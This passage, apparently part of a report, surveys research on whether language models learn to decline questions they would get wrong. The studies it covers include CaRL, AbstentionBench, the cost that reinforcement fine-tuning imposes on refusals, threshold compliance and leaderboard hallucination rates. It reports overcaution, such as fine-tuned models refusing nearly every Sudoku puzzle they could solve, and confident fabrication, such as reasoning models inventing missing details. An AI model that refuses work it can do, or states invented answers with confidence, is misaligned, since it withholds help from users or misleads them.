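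## Whether learned caution carries over to new questions and later training

The caution a model learns on its training questions is useful only if it carries over to new questions and survives later training for other purposes.

Learned caution can be too narrow or too broad. Suppose trainers teach a model to decline the DEEPSEEK question and a few hundred other letter-counting questions. If the model only memorises those words, it will still confidently miscount the letters in a new one. If it learns to decline whatever looks unfamiliar, it will also refuse new puzzles it could have solved. To detect excessive caution, a test must also include questions the model can answer, because a model that declines everything would get full marks on a test of only the questions it gets wrong.

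### From number puzzles to Sudoku

Guan and colleagues tested this with CaRL, which rewrites a model's failed attempts as refusals. They trained two models on Countdown puzzles, then gave them 100 Sudoku puzzles. Sudoku takes much longer reasoning than Countdown, so the test shows whether a model has simply learned to give up when its reasoning gets long.

| Model and training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Failures answered wrongly |
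|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 46.9% | 5.6% | 47.5% | 89.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers and refusals | 0% | 95.3% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| CaRL | 46.3% | 30.6% | 23.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, none | 50.8% | 9.6% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers and refusals | 0% | 90.5% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| CaRL | 44.9% | 35.5% | 19.6% | 36.0% |

(The paper lists higher refusal rates for some rows, such as 36.6% for the 8B CaRL model, but these don't fit its other figures. The "declined" and "wrong" columns here follow from its accuracy and from a reliability score that gives half a point for a refusal.)

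Fine-tuning had come close to CaRL on Countdown but did poorly on Sudoku. Both fine-tuned models declined nearly every puzzle, although they had solved about half of them before training. They also got the few they attempted wrong, so fine-tuning may have made them worse at solving Sudoku as well as more likely to decline. Guan and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models memorised patterns, while models trained with CaRL learned something about the limits of their ability.

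CaRL did much better, but its caution weakened away from the training puzzles. The 8B model gave a wrong answer in only 7% of its failures on Countdown, compared with 43% on Sudoku. Its scores on two other tests imply about 55% on GPQA, the graduate science questions, and about 69% on AIME 2024. Before training, it had declined almost no questions on those two tests, so some caution carried over. Accuracy fell by less than two points on each. The larger model's caution came with a bigger loss of accuracy on Sudoku, about six points.

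### Questions that nobody can answer

Researchers often measure caution across many subjects by asking questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets, alongside questions that do have answers. Some concern things nobody knows, and others rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or leave out a necessary detail. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without giving the dog's weight.

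A careful reader can see that the question about the dog leaves out its weight. The question about the Ds in DEEPSEEK includes everything needed to answer it, so declining it requires some information about the model's own weaknesses. A model could therefore be good at spotting unanswerable questions and still give wrong answers with complete confidence on questions it reliably gets wrong.

Arora and colleagues used this benchmark to test whether caution learned on mathematics carries over to subjects such as history, medicine and geography. Their method, GracefulRL, trains a model to adjust its caution to an instruction, and they kept those instructions in the test. They scored the refusals with F1, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were on unanswerable questions) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined):

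F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model scored 0.472 with a fairly optimistic instruction (*c* = 0.2, where *c* is the reward for declining) and 0.677 with the most cautious one (*c* = 0.8). Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a standard instruction-tuned model, scored 0.590. An instruction the model had seen only in mathematics therefore changed its behaviour elsewhere, though the size of the change varied by dataset.

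The scores are weaker evidence that the model declined the right questions. Of the 8,220 test questions, 44.7% were unanswerable. Pooled over all of them, a model that declined every question would have a precision of 44.7%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.62. Arora and colleagues report an average over datasets, for which the figure would differ somewhat. An F1 of 0.62 is higher than the instruction-tuned model's score and not far below the cautious model's, so much of the rise from 0.472 could come from declining more often regardless of the question.

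The scoring also treated the two models differently. A program searched the GracefulRL model's replies for the exact words "I don't know", while a language model judged the other model's replies by a broader definition that includes caveats. Declining a question that has an answer also counts as a mistake on the benchmark, even if the model would have got it wrong. Arora and colleagues point out that their training teaches the model to decline such questions, so the F1 score may be too harsh on it.

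The task changed less in their Minesweeper experiment, where the model trained on games of up to eight turns and was tested on games of up to twelve.

### Reasoning training can undo refusals

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that size made almost no difference to how often they declined unanswerable questions. However, two models trained for reasoning were on average 24% worse at abstaining than the instruction-tuned models they were built from. They were worse even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. When a question left out a necessary detail, the reasoning models often invented it and then solved the problem.

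The 24% figure comes from only two models, s1.1 and a version of Llama called DeepSeek R1 Distill. Both were trained to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. The evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Recall mostly rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, apart from a sharp drop on questions with missing context, and then fell during reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

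Longer reasoning didn't help either. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, it became more accurate, but it got no better at refusing unanswerable maths problems and sometimes refused them less often. It often expressed doubt in its reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. The models in these tests are old, so the comparisons between versions of one model matter more than the scores themselves.

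Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often four models declined to answer before and after being trained with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also declined less often after training.

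They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini had made by editing ordinary problems. For example, one problem begins with consecutive positive integers starting with 1, says that someone erased a number, and gives the average of the rest. Without the words "starting with 1", nobody can work out the erased number. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, whereas one trained on the mixture replied "I don't know". These are the results after training:

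| Model | Unanswerable maths declined: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Unanswerable factual questions declined: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Right on GSM8K: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 83% | 79% |
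| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 80% | 80% |

The smallest model learned to decline reliably only when at least 30% of the problems were unanswerable. On AMC 2023, a harder test with only 40 problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points across the four models.

Shi and colleagues take the results on factual questions as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all the factual questions were unanswerable and all the answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline anything other than mathematics would also have scored close to 100%. Given the Sudoku results, that possibility needs to be ruled out.

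On an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. On an unanswerable one, only "I don't know" earned 1. This reward doesn't directly teach a model to decline answerable problems it reliably gets wrong, but it could do so indirectly. Suppose a model has probability *p* of answering correctly and estimates a probability *q* that the problem has no answer. Answering then earns *p* on average and declining earns *q*. If the model always gets the problem wrong, *p* is zero, so even a slight suspicion that the problem has no answer makes declining the better choice. For the answerable problems, Shi and colleagues report only accuracy, which doesn't show how often models declined the ones they reliably got wrong.

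### Whether models obey a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues proposed that test instructions state a confidence target, so that one model could suit many penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models follow such instructions. It covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at release. The prompt gave a threshold *t* and stated that declining scores *t*. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering has a higher expected score than declining when the chance of being right is above *t*.

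Moon also tried adding one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of 500 factual questions that the 12 versions declined:

| Prompt | No threshold | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised refusals from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference. Without the line, the models refused slightly less often at the stricter threshold. Someone who tested only one threshold could easily mistake the effect of the line for the models following the rule.

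A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one, unless the threshold changes its confidence in the answer. But without the added line, the models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version did it on 40%.

The models' poor estimates of their own accuracy don't fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a measure where following the threshold exactly scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their refusals by only about three points.

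The strongest models may do better. According to Moon, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had declined every question.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon then trained the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 to follow the rule. For each training question, Moon used a selector-style estimate of the chance that the original model's answer was right, and the target was to answer only when this estimate exceeded the stated threshold. The training examples used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, plus prompts that told the model always to answer.

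The model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered only 17%, though it should have answered more because the rule is more lenient. At 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, it answered 4%, 1% and 0%. Its choices were also no better than those of a control trained on labels from another model. Moon concludes that the model had learned which questions are hard in general, not which ones it would get wrong.

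The trained caution also depended on the wording of the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question raised the share of questions the model answered from 1% to over 93%. The line doesn't mention the penalty or how sure the model should be, so a user who only wanted short replies would have removed most of the caution by accident.

Training on four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) fixed part of the problem. The model then answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it almost never declined a question that it answered at a stricter threshold. At 0.4 and 0.6, which it hadn't seen in training, it scored better than it would have by declining everything. But asking for short replies still made it answer 93% of questions at 0.75. This version was also trained on more examples, and Moon trained it only once, so it isn't clear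 how much of the improvement came from the extra thresholds.

The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining earns 0, the trained model averaged +0.088 points per question, compared with −0.054 for the original model. External thresholds can also fail on new questions. One that Moon calibrated on TriviaQA did worse than declining every question when applied at 0.75 to PopQA, another set of factual questions.

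### Later training moves the signs of doubt

A model's refusals, and any selector that screens its answers, depend on signs of doubt that later training can change. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems by different methods. They measured confidence from the *k* most likely next fragments at each position:

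confidence = −(1/*k*) × Σ log *p*

The value is higher when one fragment dominates. With *k* = 2, probabilities of 50% and 50% give 0.69, while 99% and 1% give 2.31.

They measured confidence once before the model began to reason, to see whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. They also averaged it over each finished solution, to see whether a vote among the most confident solutions was more accurate than a vote among all of them. The table averages over four sets of competition problems:

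| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all solutions | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation from a larger model on the student's own attempts | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model was usually more confident at the start of problems it would fail than at the start of problems it would solve. A selector that declined low-confidence questions would therefore have tended to decline the ones the model could solve. The confidence scores were still informative, since reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.68, better than the original model's. But a developer would need new questions with known answers to discover the reversal.

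Confidence in finished solutions changed in the opposite way, becoming useful after reinforcement learning and misleading after distillation. Towards the end, the distilled model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones. This suggests that a model trained with a binary reward should reason before deciding whether to decline. The study covers one model and one subject, and two of the four test sets have only 30 problems each.

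Preference training can cause a smaller change that is easier to correct. In all four model families Moon tested, it made the models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by 9.3 percentage points on average. Accuracy and the ranking of answers by confidence barely changed. Rescaling the probabilities with a single number, called a temperature, removed nearly all the difference in calibration.

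Even continuing the same training can make a model less accurate while its calibration improves. Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with RLCR, which rewards both correct answers and calibrated probabilities. Its accuracy on AIME peaked at around step 400 and then declined, while its Brier score generally kept improving, so a developer who tracked only calibration would have missed the decline.

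None of these studies gave further ordinary training to a model that had learned to decline questions it reliably gets wrong. The closest evidence is the fall in refusals that Shi and colleagues found, and the CaRL experiments, in which ordinary reinforcement learning almost eliminated a model's existing refusals on Countdown. Both suggest that developers who want a model to stay cautious should include refusals in every later stage of training.

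### Where leading models stand

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how leading models behave on factual questions they can't answer. Its AA-Omniscience test has about 6,000 questions, and a model can answer or decline each one. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals).

The rate excludes right answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not what share of its answers are wrong.

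The figures for October 2026 come from Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, and the one for November from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*:

| Model | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |

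Leading models therefore differ widely in how they treat questions they can't answer, and developers can change this quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy didn't fall, so the extra refusals must mostly have replaced wrong answers.

Without the accuracy figure, a low rate can mislead. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. The last column below is the firm's overall index, which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer:

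| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| Declines half the questions at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% | 10 |
| Declines 30 it would miss and 10 it would get right | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% | 40 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Declining at random requires no judgement, but it cuts the rate from 100% to 29%. It also lowers the index, because the model loses more right answers than wrong ones. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. A model that knows few of the answers can reach such a rate by declining nearly everything.

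A model with a high hallucination rate can also have a fairly good overall record. On the same leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and an index of 43, one point behind the leader. Given those two figures, it must have got about 24% of the questions wrong and declined only about 9%, for a hallucination rate of about 73%. It could still suit someone who can check its answers.
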